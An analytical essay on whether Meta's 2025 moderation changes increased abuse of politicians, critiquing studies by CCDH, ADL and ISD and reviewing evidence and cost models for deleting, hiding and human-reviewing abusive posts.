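CCDH had predicted that abuse would surge after Meta's policy changes, and it campaigns for Meta to reverse them. In *Safety Off*, it argues that the surge in abuse and the fall in enforcement "track one another almost exactly". But Meta published its enforcement figures quarterly, so there are only a few points to compare within a year. Any other lasting change in January 2025 would track the abuse about as well.

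Some news reports link the increase to the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States, which Meta announced at the same time. Ending the programme is unlikely to have caused the increase directly, because fact-checkers assess whether claims are true, and abuse such as "somebody should shoot her" isn't a factual claim.

A change in Meta's recommendations is a much more plausible explanation for the growth in comments. Meta had been limiting political content in users' feeds, but in early 2025 it reversed that policy and began recommending such content more aggressively. Ynetnews links this change to the growth.

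Showing politicians' posts to more people can raise the share of abuse as well as the amount. People who follow a politician mostly like her, while a recommended post also reaches people who strongly dislike her. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in 2,000 comments from followers is a threat, compared with one in 500 from strangers. If strangers went from writing 20% of the comments to writing 60%, the share of threats would rise from 0.08% to 0.14%, the same increase that CCDH found, with no change in moderation. But this explanation doesn't fit the harassment findings well either, since strangers should also harass politicians more.

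In KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds*, John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, says the problem is companies using their algorithms to amplify abuse, not people posting it. Curtis has proposed a bill that would let people sue platforms over harm from such algorithms, so he has a stake in this explanation. If he is right, Meta still caused part of the increase, but restoring its old classifiers would not undo that part.

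The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published an earlier study, *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025). It covers 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. ADL scored the comments with its own antisemitism classifier and with Google's Perspective. Until 4 February, the 30 members together received an average of 6.5 antisemitic comments a day. After that they received almost 30 a day, or about one each.

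On the same date, however, the total number of comments rose eightfold, so the antisemitic share must have fallen by more than 40%. ADL's total implies that the members went from receiving about 630 comments a day to about 5,000, and that the antisemitic share fell from about 1% to 0.6%.

ADL described the proportions as "relatively consistent" and suggested that Meta was reducing all moderation. But weaker moderation could have multiplied all comments by eight only if Meta had been deleting seven out of every eight comments before February, nearly all of them harmless. A change in recommendations or a burst of public interest in Congress is far more likely. The timing also weakens ADL's interpretation, because all but six days of its "before" period came after Meta announced the changes on 7 January, although Meta may have taken some weeks to put them into effect.

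Meta made a similar objection. In JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy*, a Meta spokesman pointed out that ADL had itself noted a "decrease in the rate of antisemitic comments". Meta also said that its old rules would have allowed all but one of ADL's examples. One of the published examples called a lawmaker a "moron Jew", and another called a lawmaker a "Zionist shill".

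Antisemitic comments may not be typical of other abusive comments. JNS's *The data makes it undeniable*, an opinion piece critical of Meta, reports that toxic comments in the ADL study rose 13-fold. If so, the toxic share rose by about 60% while the antisemitic share fell. Perspective counts plain rudeness as toxic, so much of that increase could be angrier political argument that Meta's rules allow.

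The two studies differ on whether the share of hate rose, which isn't surprising, since ADL looked only at antisemitism and covered a much shorter period. Both found that the number of comments on politicians' pages grew enormously in early 2025. ADL published its results a month after the last comments it studied were posted, so the growth is unlikely to be due only to older comments having disappeared.

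### A violent year in politics

The first six months CCDH studied included a presidential election campaign, and the second six included the start of Trump's new term. It isn't clear which would be expected to attract more abuse. Looking at platforms that Meta doesn't run is one way to find out how much politics contributed.

The best data over time come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism. *Tick tock traitor* (Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak, 2026) tracked violent rhetoric about 26 prominent American officials from October 2021 to September 2025, using posts from X, Reddit, Bluesky, YouTube and online forums, but not Facebook.

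The researchers found about 16 million posts in which an official's name appeared near a violent word and drew a random 5% sample. Language models then picked out about 8,500 posts with violent rhetoric against the officials. Violent rhetoric included explicit and veiled threats, wishes for someone's death and some dehumanising language. It excluded ordinary insults, demands to jail an official, and phrases such as "get rid of him" that could refer to an election.

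Violent posts were 241% more common in the last year of the study than in the first. Posts about puppies, pizza and football rose by only 6%, so a general rise in posting explains little of the increase. Posts that named an official near a violent word, whether or not they threatened anyone, rose by 179%. The share of these posts that were violent therefore rose by about 22%. As on Facebook, much of the growth coincided with more discussion of the officials, though this comparison covers only discussion that used violent words.

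A rise of 241% over three years equals steady growth of about 3.5% a month. At that rate, violent posts would rise by about 23% from one six-month period to the next. The number of threats in CCDH's data rose by 322%, so a general increase in hostility towards politicians would explain only a small part of that increase. It could explain more of the 66% rise in their share, but the two studies measure different things and the growth was not steady.

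Individual events can increase abuse of a politician by far more than the fourfold rise on Facebook. Violent posts about Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, rose to 950% above their monthly median during the wildfires of January 2025, and to 1,600% above it as protests in Los Angeles escalated that June. Both spikes fall in or around CCDH's second period. Newsom is not a member of the House, but a similar spike for a few heavily followed members could have distorted CCDH's totals.

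Politicians also provoke some of the threats. On X, 85% of the violent posts that mentioned one public figure's account targeted somebody else, such as a judge. A classifier that assumed comments on a politician's page were about that politician would therefore misidentify the target of some threats, so Doctor and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify whom each post targeted.

Their own accuracy figures are based on very little data. They tested the violence classifier on 700 posts and reported two false positives, two false negatives and an F1 score of 0.80 (F1 combines precision and recall). These results imply that it correctly found eight violent posts, so only about ten of the 700 were violent. The classifier's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to more than 90%.

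Threats have also spread through channels that no platform moderates. Political Wire's *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats* (2026) quotes a New York Times investigation, based on hundreds of official records, that found thousands of violent threats against elected officials between 2024 and August 2026. The threats arrived by mail, voicemail and text, and officeholders told the newspaper that the problem was getting worse. Meta's classifiers never screened these channels, so something else must be contributing to the increase there. Social media could still play a part if people who get used to threatening politicians online go on to phone their offices.

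### Labels, deletions and the choice of members

Because threats are so rare, a classifier that wrongly flagged just one in 2,000 harmless comments would add about 2,800 false positives in the second period, more than a third of the total CCDH reported.

The reported accuracy of 79% probably doesn't apply to all 7.8 million comments. If it did, the classifier would have made about 1.6 million mistakes. It flagged only 102,000 comments as abusive, so at least 1.5 million of those mistakes would have to be abuse that it missed. More likely, people checked a sample with a much higher proportion of abuse, or 79% is the share of flagged comments that they agreed were abusive. In the second case, about 21,000 of the 102,000 flagged comments were not abusive.

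Errors like these can understate the increase as well as exaggerate it. If the classifier wrongly flagged the same small share of harmless comments in both periods, the measured rise would be smaller than the real one. For example, if 79% of the threats it flagged in the second period were genuine, the share of comments that were genuine threats would have doubled, instead of rising by the measured 66%.

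The increase could be false if the classifier became less precise. After an assassination or a riot, for instance, more of the comments that mention violence may be quoting or condemning it. If 95% of flagged comments were truly abusive in the first period but only 74% in the second, for an average of 79%, the real share of abuse would not have changed. I doubt that precision fell so far, but ruling it out would require separate checks for each period.

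If CCDH collected everything at once, comments from the first period had also been online about six months longer on average, which gave Meta more time to remove them and users more time to delete them. This could explain the whole rise in the share of threats only if threats disappeared about 8% a month faster than harmless comments. In Tonneau and colleagues' eight-language sample of tweets, hateful tweets disappeared about as often as neutral ones. Deletion therefore probably explains at most part of the increase on Facebook.

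WIRED sent Meta a list of the abusive comments cited in CCDH's study, and many of them disappeared from Facebook hours before the study came out. Meta did not comment on the examples to WIRED, but a spokesperson later said that it had removed content it found to violate its policies. This suggests that at least some of the comments broke Meta's rules and that Meta had missed them for a year or more.

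The choice of members could also have affected the results. If CCDH ranked politicians by their followers at the end of the period, its list would favour those who became famous during 2025, and they would have received more comments whatever Meta did. Repeating the count without Greene would help to test whether the results depend on a few people.

### Why Meta's average could stay flat

Meta responded to *Safety Off* by saying that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. It also said it could not address CCDH's claims because it had not received the study before publication. In May 2025, Meta had already said in a quarterly report that the January changes had had minimal impact, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

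Meta's statement can be true even if hate on politicians' pages rose as much as CCDH found. Politicians' pages account for a tiny share of views. Even if they made up one in a hundred, a rise in hate from 0.31% to 0.54% of those views would add only 0.0023 percentage points to the overall figure. Meta publishes prevalence in ranges such as 0.06–0.07%, so a change that small would usually not alter the published range.

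The real effect on prevalence would be even smaller. The 5.6 million comments in CCDH's second period were at most about one in 70,000 of the items people posted on Facebook and Instagram. Few users scroll through thousands of replies to a politician's post, so a threat near the bottom adds almost nothing to prevalence, even though the politician's staff may read it.

Meta's reply also leaves out two of the three categories. One is threats, whose share on the members' pages rose by two-thirds. The other is bullying and harassment. Meta itself reported a slight rise in the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook in early 2025, although CCDH's data show no rise in the category's share.

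Meta's looser rules on hateful conduct may also have lowered the prevalence it measured, which would hide some increase in posts that still break the rules.

In an open letter to Zuckerberg, *Meta must stop enabling violent threats & abuse*, CCDH asks Meta to release data on how it enforces these policies. Separate monthly counts of comments posted on and removed from politicians' pages would come much closer to settling the argument than either side's current numbers do.

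### Threats on X since 2022

The first year of ISD's series ended only weeks before Musk bought Twitter, and 68% of the violent posts were on X. The 241% rise therefore seems at first to measure what followed the staff cuts.

Cuts to moderation are a poor explanation for the rise in violent rhetoric against politicians, because the last year of the study began almost two years after the layoffs. Violent rhetoric rose by 364% against Republicans and by 124% against Democrats, and the gap between the parties opened only after the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024. Trump alone was the target of 47% of the violent posts. If the cuts had been the main cause, violent rhetoric would probably have risen markedly soon after them, and the increase would probably not have depended so heavily on one man.

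The series also combines several platforms, so the 241% figure does not describe X alone. Doctor and colleagues added Bluesky in February 2024, and its users, like Reddit's, aimed more of their violent posts at officials on the right. They say that changes in their sources affected the results only slightly. X supplied 68% of the violent posts, but this mostly reflects how much data they could collect there, since X also supplied 68% of the posts about puppies, pizza and football.

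The keyword search would have missed coded threats. After the midterm elections of November 2026, for instance, a Facebook user posted a picture of a sniper with the words "Vote from the rooftops", a slogan that means taking up arms if voting fails. Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* describes this post and several like it. If such slogans became more common over the four years, the true rise was larger than ISD measured.

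While checking posts by hand, ISD researchers found dozens still online that broke the platforms' own rules. One was a death threat against Biden and Trump that stayed up even after it led to a shootout with law enforcement. Systems that look for known extremist groups would not have found most of the people arrested for threatening public figures between March and October 2025. Of the 71 threats that led to arrests in that period, only 15 involved someone with an identifiable extremist ideology, and one was tied to an organisation.

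A more recent CCDH study of X alone analysed replies to ten candidates in close midterm races and found that violent threats and wishes of harm rose fivefold before the vote, according to Christopher. The total was in the hundreds, so a few widely shared posts could have had a large effect. Candidates also attract more replies as an election approaches, and if total replies rose fivefold too, the share of replies containing threats or wishes of harm did not change.

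The 2022 layoffs can't explain why threats rose in autumn 2026, although a larger staff might have removed more of them. If anything, the result is a reason for caution about *Safety Off*, because threats can multiply by five within a single campaign on a platform that made its deepest staff cuts years earlier.

All four studies concern American officials, and Trump dominates much of the data. British or German politicians would provide a better test of the Twitter cuts, because the abuse they receive should depend much less on American elections. A useful comparison would count both abusive replies and all replies to the same politicians for a year before and a year after October 2022. Neither HateAid's survey of German politicians nor Ofcom's work with 23 British MPs measured abuse on Twitter before and after the cuts.

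## Does removing abusive posts reduce later abuse?

When Facebook deletes a comment for violence or incitement and warns its author, that person breaks the rules less often for at least four weeks, according to a large study. Hiding comments without telling their authors had no detectable effect on what people posted later, either on Facebook or in two trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. All this evidence comes from users in general, and a politician whom hundreds of strangers each insult once would probably benefit less.

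Removing an abusive post can reduce abuse in three ways: fewer people see it, its author may be less abusive afterwards, and other people may not join in. These effects can occur separately. If a platform deletes a rape threat before the target sees it, she is spared that message even if the sender threatens somebody else the next day.

### Comments on either side of a threshold

People whose comments Facebook deletes differ from people whose comments it leaves up, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the effect of deletion. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, avoided this problem by using the score thresholds at which Facebook automatically acts on comments. They studied 412 million public comments that 1.3 million US adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. If Facebook's classifier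 for violence and incitement scored a comment above one threshold, Facebook hid it from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author.

Suppose the deletion threshold is 0.90. Comments scoring 0.899 and 0.901 are about equally nasty and come from similar users on average, so which comments cross the threshold is almost a matter of chance. If users whose comments scored just above it behave better afterwards than users whose comments scored just below it, deletion is the likely reason.

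The threshold doesn't fully determine which comments are deleted, because Facebook deletes some lower-scoring comments after user reports and leaves up some higher-scoring ones. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if that chance rises from 20% to 60% and later violations fall by 0.05 per person, each deletion prevents 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125 violations.

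In the table, violations are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. A short thread had 20 or fewer comments before the borderline one.

| | Average just below the threshold | Effect of one deletion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time offender's violations, 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| First-time offender's violations, 28 days | | −0.19 | −0.29 to −0.09 |
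| First-time offender's posts and comments, 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
| First-time offender's posts and comments, 28 days | | −2.0 | −10.1 to +6.1 |
| Violations in short threads | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Violations in short threads by other people | | −0.88 | −1.53 to −0.22 |
| Violations in long threads | | +2.3 | −3.0 to +7.6 |

When Facebook deleted a first-time offender's post, that user's violations roughly halved in the following week. First-time offenders also posted about a third less. The drop in posting faded, but the drop in violations lasted. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, broke the rules less often too.

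In short threads, one deletion prevented nearly one later violation, partly because people posted about 13 fewer comments than the roughly 28 expected without it. The researchers found no significant effect in long threads, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a larger reduction than in short threads or an increase in violations.

Most of the improvement in short threads came from people other than the author, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take as a sign that deletion stops conversations from derailing. But Facebook was already hiding most comments just below the deletion threshold, so deletion changed little of what readers saw. Hiding a visible comment changed what they saw much more, yet it had no significant effect. Deletion may instead have helped because warned authors stopped coming back to argue, which gave everyone else less to respond to.

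These results apply to borderline comments, and people who post blatant threats may react differently. The study also counts only violations that Facebook acted on, so a user who learned to disguise threats would appear to have reformed.

### Hiding posts without telling anyone

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials, each with 100,000 Nextdoor users. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid comments that a member had reported and that its own model predicted moderators would remove. In the second, which began in November 2023, it used Google's Perspective to score posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them, and hid those scoring at least 0.7. Neither filter significantly changed how much people used the site or how much offensive material they wrote.

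The filters did reduce exposure, but by very different amounts. The filter that waited for reports cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, probably because many people had read the comments before anyone reported them. The filter that scored new material cut views of offensive comments by about 70% and of offensive posts by 95%. The comparison is rough, because the trials defined "offensive" differently and the second counted only what Perspective detected. Still, it suggests that under Meta's 2025 decision to wait for reports of less severe abuse, even a successful report may come too late for most readers.

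The trials are weaker evidence that hiding abuse leaves behaviour unchanged. In the second trial, only about one in every 1,700 posts seen by users without the filter was offensive, so hiding nearly all of them barely changed what people read. Users also wrote only about two offensive comments per 1,000 people. The researchers could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations, which for offensive comments is roughly half the average, so they could easily have missed a fall of a quarter in those comments.

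In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them. It used a low toxicity threshold of 0.3 and hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, which reduced the average toxicity of what the group saw by 73%. The group's own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

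The extension punished nobody, so this is good evidence that toxicity spreads from one user to another. Some of the effect may occur because people can't answer an insult they haven't seen. The participants were volunteers who used social media heavily on desktop computers, and most joined through advertisements on Twitter, so other users might respond differently.

Some abuse may also have moved elsewhere. People in the treated group spent 9% less time on Facebook and 22% more on related websites where the extension did not work, such as Reddit. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, a 2025 experiment, gives another reason for caution, because people shared fewer toxic posts mainly as a result of viewing fewer posts overall, and only partly because they became less willing to share toxic ones.

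Grüning and Katsaros suggest that deleting comments changed people's behaviour on Facebook because Facebook told them about the deletion, whereas people whose comments were hidden didn't know. They cite an earlier Twitter trial in which asking people to reconsider an offensive reply also reduced their later offensive tweets. But Facebook's warnings came with the risk of suspension, so the Facebook results can't separate the effect of being told from the effect of a threatened penalty.

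### Reporting hateful tweets

Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, tested whether reporting hateful tweets affects their authors and targets. He collected 6,148 tweets, of which 98% contained a slur about disability and the rest denied the Holocaust. He reported a random half to Twitter.

Reporting raised the share of tweets that Twitter removed within three weeks from 2.1% to 3.5%. Users whose tweets were reported remained as active and as hateful as users whose tweets were not. Jiménez-Durán estimated from tweets and likes that the people the reported users had replied to spent about 10 more minutes a week on Twitter, or 13 minutes if annotators had judged the reply to be an attack.

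The result for authors doesn't contradict the Facebook study, because reporting led to only about 14 extra removals per 1,000 tweets. Even if every extra removal had stopped the author from posting hateful tweets, average hatefulness would have fallen by only about 1.4%, too little to detect.

The result for the people attacked is harder to explain. Twitter also told Jiménez-Durán that it had found violations by 114 of the 3,074 reported accounts for which he could see no sanction, perhaps because it had locked them temporarily. Together with the extra removals, these make up about 5% of reported accounts. If only the people these accounts attacked had responded, they would have had to triple their time on Twitter to raise the average by 10%.

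Hidden sanctions may have been much more common than this, since Twitter notified him about only 13% of the reported accounts that it visibly sanctioned. If so, the authors' unchanged behaviour would be stronger evidence that sanctions do not reform them. The increase among the people attacked could also be partly due to chance.

### How quickly a post has to disappear

Removing a post can't undo the views it has already had, and most posts attract attention early. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites estimates that half of the reactions to a post come within 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook and 20 hours on Instagram.

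They model harmful posts as a chain in which each post leads directly to an average of *n* others. Those lead to more, so the expected total, including the original, is:

1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *n*)

If *n* is 0.75, the total is four posts. If removal after a day reduces *n* to 0.65, the total falls by 29%, to about 2.9.

Schneider and Rizoiu estimated that removing harmful tweets after 24 hours would prevent 29% of harmful follow-on posts under the hashtag #climatescam and 13% under tags such as #americafirst. Removal prevents more when posts provoke longer chains of follow-on posts. They assumed that the platform would also remove every harmful follow-on post after the same delay. Neither set of tweets was chosen to study abuse of individuals.

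Real removals have prevented similar or smaller shares of engagement. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) examined public Facebook posts and found that removal prevented 24% to 30% of the engagement predicted for the removed posts, according to Northeastern University (2025). Most of those posts were spam. Removal can prevent even less when a platform is slow to change its policies. Around the time of the US Capitol riot in January 2021, Facebook took nearly a week to implement one policy change, which probably delayed the removal of 995 posts. By then the posts had received more than two million engagements, and removing them prevented less than 1% of the total, according to *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023).

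*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the EU's public database to estimate how long illegal posts stayed online in 2024. The average was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram and 286 on YouTube. For illegal hate speech, it was 10 days on TikTok and 12 on YouTube. Platforms make few of their moderation decisions on legal grounds, so these delays may not be typical.

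In the team's simulation, removing illegal posts after an average of less than nine hours prevented at least 95% of exposure to them, while removing them after an average of one day prevented about 60%. That 60% is much higher than Schneider and Rizoiu's 13% to 29%, partly because a one-day average includes many faster removals, with about one post in five removed within six hours.

Much of the delay probably comes before anyone reports a post. Platforms say they typically respond to reports within a day, so average delays of weeks are hard to explain unless posts go unnoticed for a long time. Responding to reports faster, as X has promised to do in Britain, can't shorten that earlier delay, but classifiers can if they recognise the abuse.

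### Germany's law and hate offline

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which threatened large platforms with fines for failing to remove illegal hate, took full effect in January 2018. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, examined tweets containing the word "refugee". After the law took effect, toxicity fell by 19% among users whose earlier tweets had been in the most toxic quarter and by 5% among followers of the far-right party AfD, each compared with other users.

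The 5% estimate is safer. Some people in the most toxic quarter were probably unusually angry at the time and would have calmed down anyway. Choosing users because they follow a party largely avoids this problem. Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, also found less hate in German tweets about migration after the law. The University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* describes how the project used Austria for comparison.

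Jiménez Durán and colleagues could see only tweets that were still online, so their figures combine the effect of deletion with any change in what people wrote. Deletion may not have been the larger factor, since most of the hateful German tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' 2022 sample stayed up despite the law. It is also unclear how much lawful speech platforms removed. The German government said in 2020 that it lacked the data to judge the quality of their decisions.

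Anti-refugee attacks also fell more in places where the AfD had more Facebook followers per person. Each increase of one standard deviation went with a 1% larger fall in attacks. In a separate comparison with a weighted combination of other countries, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than expected.

The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and social media users' attitudes to refugees did not improve. This suggests that the law made attacks harder to organise without changing minds. The refugee crisis was also subsiding, which could also have reduced attacks, but the researchers found that places with many AfD followers and places with few had followed similar trends before the law.

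### One insult each from many people

None of these studies measured abuse of politicians separately. The Facebook results suggest that a politician would benefit only a little from the drop in abuse by people whose comments are deleted. If 100 first-time offenders each post one abusive comment about her and Facebook deletes them all, the study implies about 12 fewer violations over the next week and 19 over four weeks. The prevented comments could have been aimed at anyone, so if one in ten would have been about her, she would receive one or two fewer in a month. She would gain more if Facebook also deleted abuse of everyone else, since some of those authors might otherwise have gone on to abuse her.

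Discouraging other commenters could help more, but the evidence for that comes from short threads. The 100 members of Congress in CCDH's Facebook study each received about 300 comments a day on average in the first half of 2025, so their average thread had more than 20 comments unless they posted more than 15 times a day. Facebook could still act before a thread gets long. But if deletion works mainly by stopping authors from coming back to argue, it will do less about strangers who leave one insult and never return.

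Removing an account may reduce later abuse more when many people take their cue from it. Müller and Schwarz, cited by Jiménez Durán and colleagues, found that toxicity among Donald Trump's followers fell relative to other users after Twitter removed his account in January 2021. But the followers also became less active, and the study did not examine people who abuse politicians.

Reduced exposure to abuse is the benefit most likely to carry over to politicians, because it doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour. If a platform removes 600 insults before a minister's staff open her replies, they don't have to read them, even if all 600 senders are as hostile as before. Removal might also help her stay online, as the people attacked in Jiménez-Durán's experiment did, although most of the tweets he studied were disability slurs. Threats are an exception, because if a platform hides a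 credible one without telling the target, she may not learn that she is in danger.

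## What would reduce both kinds of error?

Platforms could probably reduce both kinds of error by using classifiers to rank posts and having people decide on the highest-ranked ones. In one simulation, this prevented 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets at a cost of about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. But the simulated reviewers acted quickly and never made a mistake, so real results would be worse. Most other measures reduce one kind of error but increase the other, or make errors less harmful without making them rarer.

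### Paying people to read the top of the list

Tonneau and colleagues ran the simulation on the tweets from September 2022 that they had already labelled. Google's Perspective scored each tweet for hate. The simulation then combined this score with the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes the tweet had drawn in its first ten minutes:

priority = hate score × log(1 + engagement)

The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from dominating the ranking. A tweet that scores 0.5 and has 20 responses gets a priority of 1.52, while one that scores 0.9 and has one response gets 0.62. A tweet with no responses gets zero, however hateful it is.

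Simulated moderators worked down the list from the top. Each read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three moderators read every tweet, so each moderator added about 267 distinct tweets a day to the total reviewed. The simulation measured the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that went to the ones the moderators reached.

The team estimated existing capacity from the number of moderators X reported for each language in autumn 2023, assuming that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. These moderators prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate in the six languages for which X reported staffing. They made a substantial difference in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

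The next table shows what it would cost to reduce both kinds of error. The dollar figures for English and for all eight languages are calculated from Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Annual cost | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing 80% of engagement with hate | 1.3% of revenue ($66 million) | $21 million | 7.9% of revenue ($400 million) |
| The same, with one reviewer per tweet | 0.4% ($20 million) | $7 million | 2.6% ($130 million) |
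| Reviewing 80% of hateful tweets | 8.2% ($420 million) | $14 million | 16.6% ($840 million) |

The first row would take 21,665 moderators, more than nine times as many as X reported for all its moderation in 2023. At the wages the study assumes, English and German would need only about 1,600. Most of the remaining cost comes from Arabic and Turkish, where the classifier ranks hate so poorly that moderators have to read much further down the list.

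In English, reviewing most hateful tweets costs about six times as much as preventing most engagement with them, because a small number of tweets draw most of the engagement. German is an exception, probably because the classifier gave low scores to some popular hateful tweets. Preventing engagement suits the general public better than it suits politicians. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no responses in the first ten minutes, so they would go to the bottom of the review queue, and a politician who reads her own replies would still see them.

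### Slower and less perfect reviewers

The simulation assumes that moderators correctly judge every hateful tweet they read. The study's own annotators did not, although they were trained native speakers working in groups of three. Of 423 tweets that were finally labeled "hateful", at least two of the three annotators had originally chosen that label for only 254. A similar panel deciding by majority would therefore have missed 40% of them.

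It also assumes that moderators act soon after a tweet appears. If half of the reactions to a tweet come within 24 minutes, as Schneider and Rizoiu report, moderators who took that long could prevent at most half of the engagement. With both corrections, the 80% in the table falls to about 24%. This is a rough figure, and the drop would be smaller for blatant hate, on which annotators agreed more often.

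The data cover only text from one day, and images and videos take longer to review. In the random samples, about seven tweets drew roughly half of all engagement with hate, so costs could be different on another day. The estimates also leave out training, management and equipment.

Other assumptions make the method look more expensive than it would be in practice. Platforms often use fewer than three reviewers per tweet, and they could rank tweets better with a newer model or with information about the author and the conversation.

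The simulation doesn't count wrongful removals, but an example shows how additional reviewers could reduce them. Suppose moderators read 32,000 high-ranking tweets, of which 1,450 are hateful. Each moderator recognises 80% of the hateful tweets and mistakes 2% of the harmless ones for hate.

| | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets removed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 290 | 611 |
| Majority of three decides | 151 | 36 |

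Using three reviewers instead of one reduces both kinds of error but triples the cost. The improvement depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. In the Kishida case, both reviewers applied the same rigid criteria, so a third would probably have agreed with them.

### Would software do better alone?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because they compare real classifiers, the newest from 2025, with hypothetical reviewers who are always right. Real reviewers make mistakes too, and Meta says its newer models make fewer.

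Reviewing posts can also harm the people who do it. EFF is otherwise critical of automated moderation, but it considers the main benefit to be sparing human moderators, who look at horrific material, often for little pay and "with devastating mental health consequences". Hiring thousands more moderators would expose them to the same material.

York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, nevertheless recommend that software help human moderators instead of replacing them, and that people decide appeals. The EFF post cites leaked documents in which Meta's system for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time", which probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent. The leak is several years old, but it points to a continuing problem. In the simulation, Arabic needs far more moderators than German,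 partly because people post many more tweets in Arabic and because classifiers handle the language worse. A company can therefore save a lot of money by automating in a language where its software is unreliable.

A fair test would compare three systems on the same random sample of posts: software alone, people reading the posts that software ranks highest, and software deciding clear cases while people decide the rest. The reviewers would work at their normal speed. A separate panel with more time and full context would determine the right answers without knowing who or what had made each decision. The platform would then publish figures for wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each language and type of abuse.

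This would not be expensive. At the prevalence found on Twitter, 100,000 random posts would include about 290 hateful ones. Having three people each label every post, at 100 posts an hour each, would take 3,000 hours and cost $60,000 at the study's English wage. Threats are much rarer, so the test would need extra posts likely to be threats, weighted to reflect how common such posts are.

If software alone made fewer mistakes of both kinds, routine human review would be hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. If the software missed fewer threats but removed more political criticism, the choice would depend on how bad each mistake is.

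### Different thresholds for threats and insults

A platform can take the seriousness of each mistake into account when it sets a threshold. Suppose a post has a probability *p* of breaking a rule. Failing to act on a violation does an amount of harm *M*, and acting on a harmless post does an amount *W*. The expected harm is *p* × *M* if the platform does nothing and (1 − *p*) × *W* if it acts. Acting is therefore better when:

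*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

A platform could respond to a possible threat by sending the post to a reviewer. If missing a real threat is nine times as bad as wasting a reviewer's time, the platform should send a post for review when the estimated probability that it is a real threat is above 0.1. For an insult to a minister, the response might be deletion. If deleting fair criticism is four times as bad as leaving up a forbidden insult, the platform should delete a post only when the estimated probability that it is forbidden is above 0.8.

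Separate thresholds still trade one kind of error for the other within each category, but they can reduce total harm. They require a classifier that scores threats separately from insults. The formula also works only if a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation, which may not be true of Perspective's scores.

Restricting a post's reach instead of deleting it makes *W* smaller, because people can still find a harmless post that was wrongly restricted. The platform can then justify a lower threshold and limit the spread of more abuse. Tonneau and colleagues recommend this, although they found no sign that Twitter was doing it consistently in 2022. If Twitter had been hiding violent hate, those tweets should have drawn less early engagement than comparable tweets, but they did not.

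Restricting a post's reach protects onlookers more than the target. If a platform removes a rape threat from search and recommendations but still delivers it to a politician's notifications, she will see it. Users also can't appeal if they don't know their posts have been restricted.

### Easier reports and better appeals

An appeal can correct a wrongful removal, and a report can correct a missed violation, if the person making the decision gets useful information. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta on both legally binding, and gave the company four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists the main changes:

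| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks needed to reach the form for illegal content | 11 to 20 | 2 |
| What the person reporting must provide | A legal explanation | A choice among common categories |
| What a person appealing can add | No explanation or evidence, by the Commission's preliminary finding | An explanation and up to three files |

The person who wrote the Peruvian post about hanging the president, for example, could explain the metaphor in an appeal. This would help only if reviewers were allowed to consider the explanation, and the post would have been offline for some time by then. Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements") that the changes leave other problems unsolved, such as unjustified account suspensions.

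Meta will also separate reports of illegal content from reports that a post breaks Meta's rules. This could confuse users, as X's separate reporting categories may have done when British Future reported racist posts about Kemi Badenoch. Someone who receives a threat shouldn't have to know whether it is illegal before reporting it.

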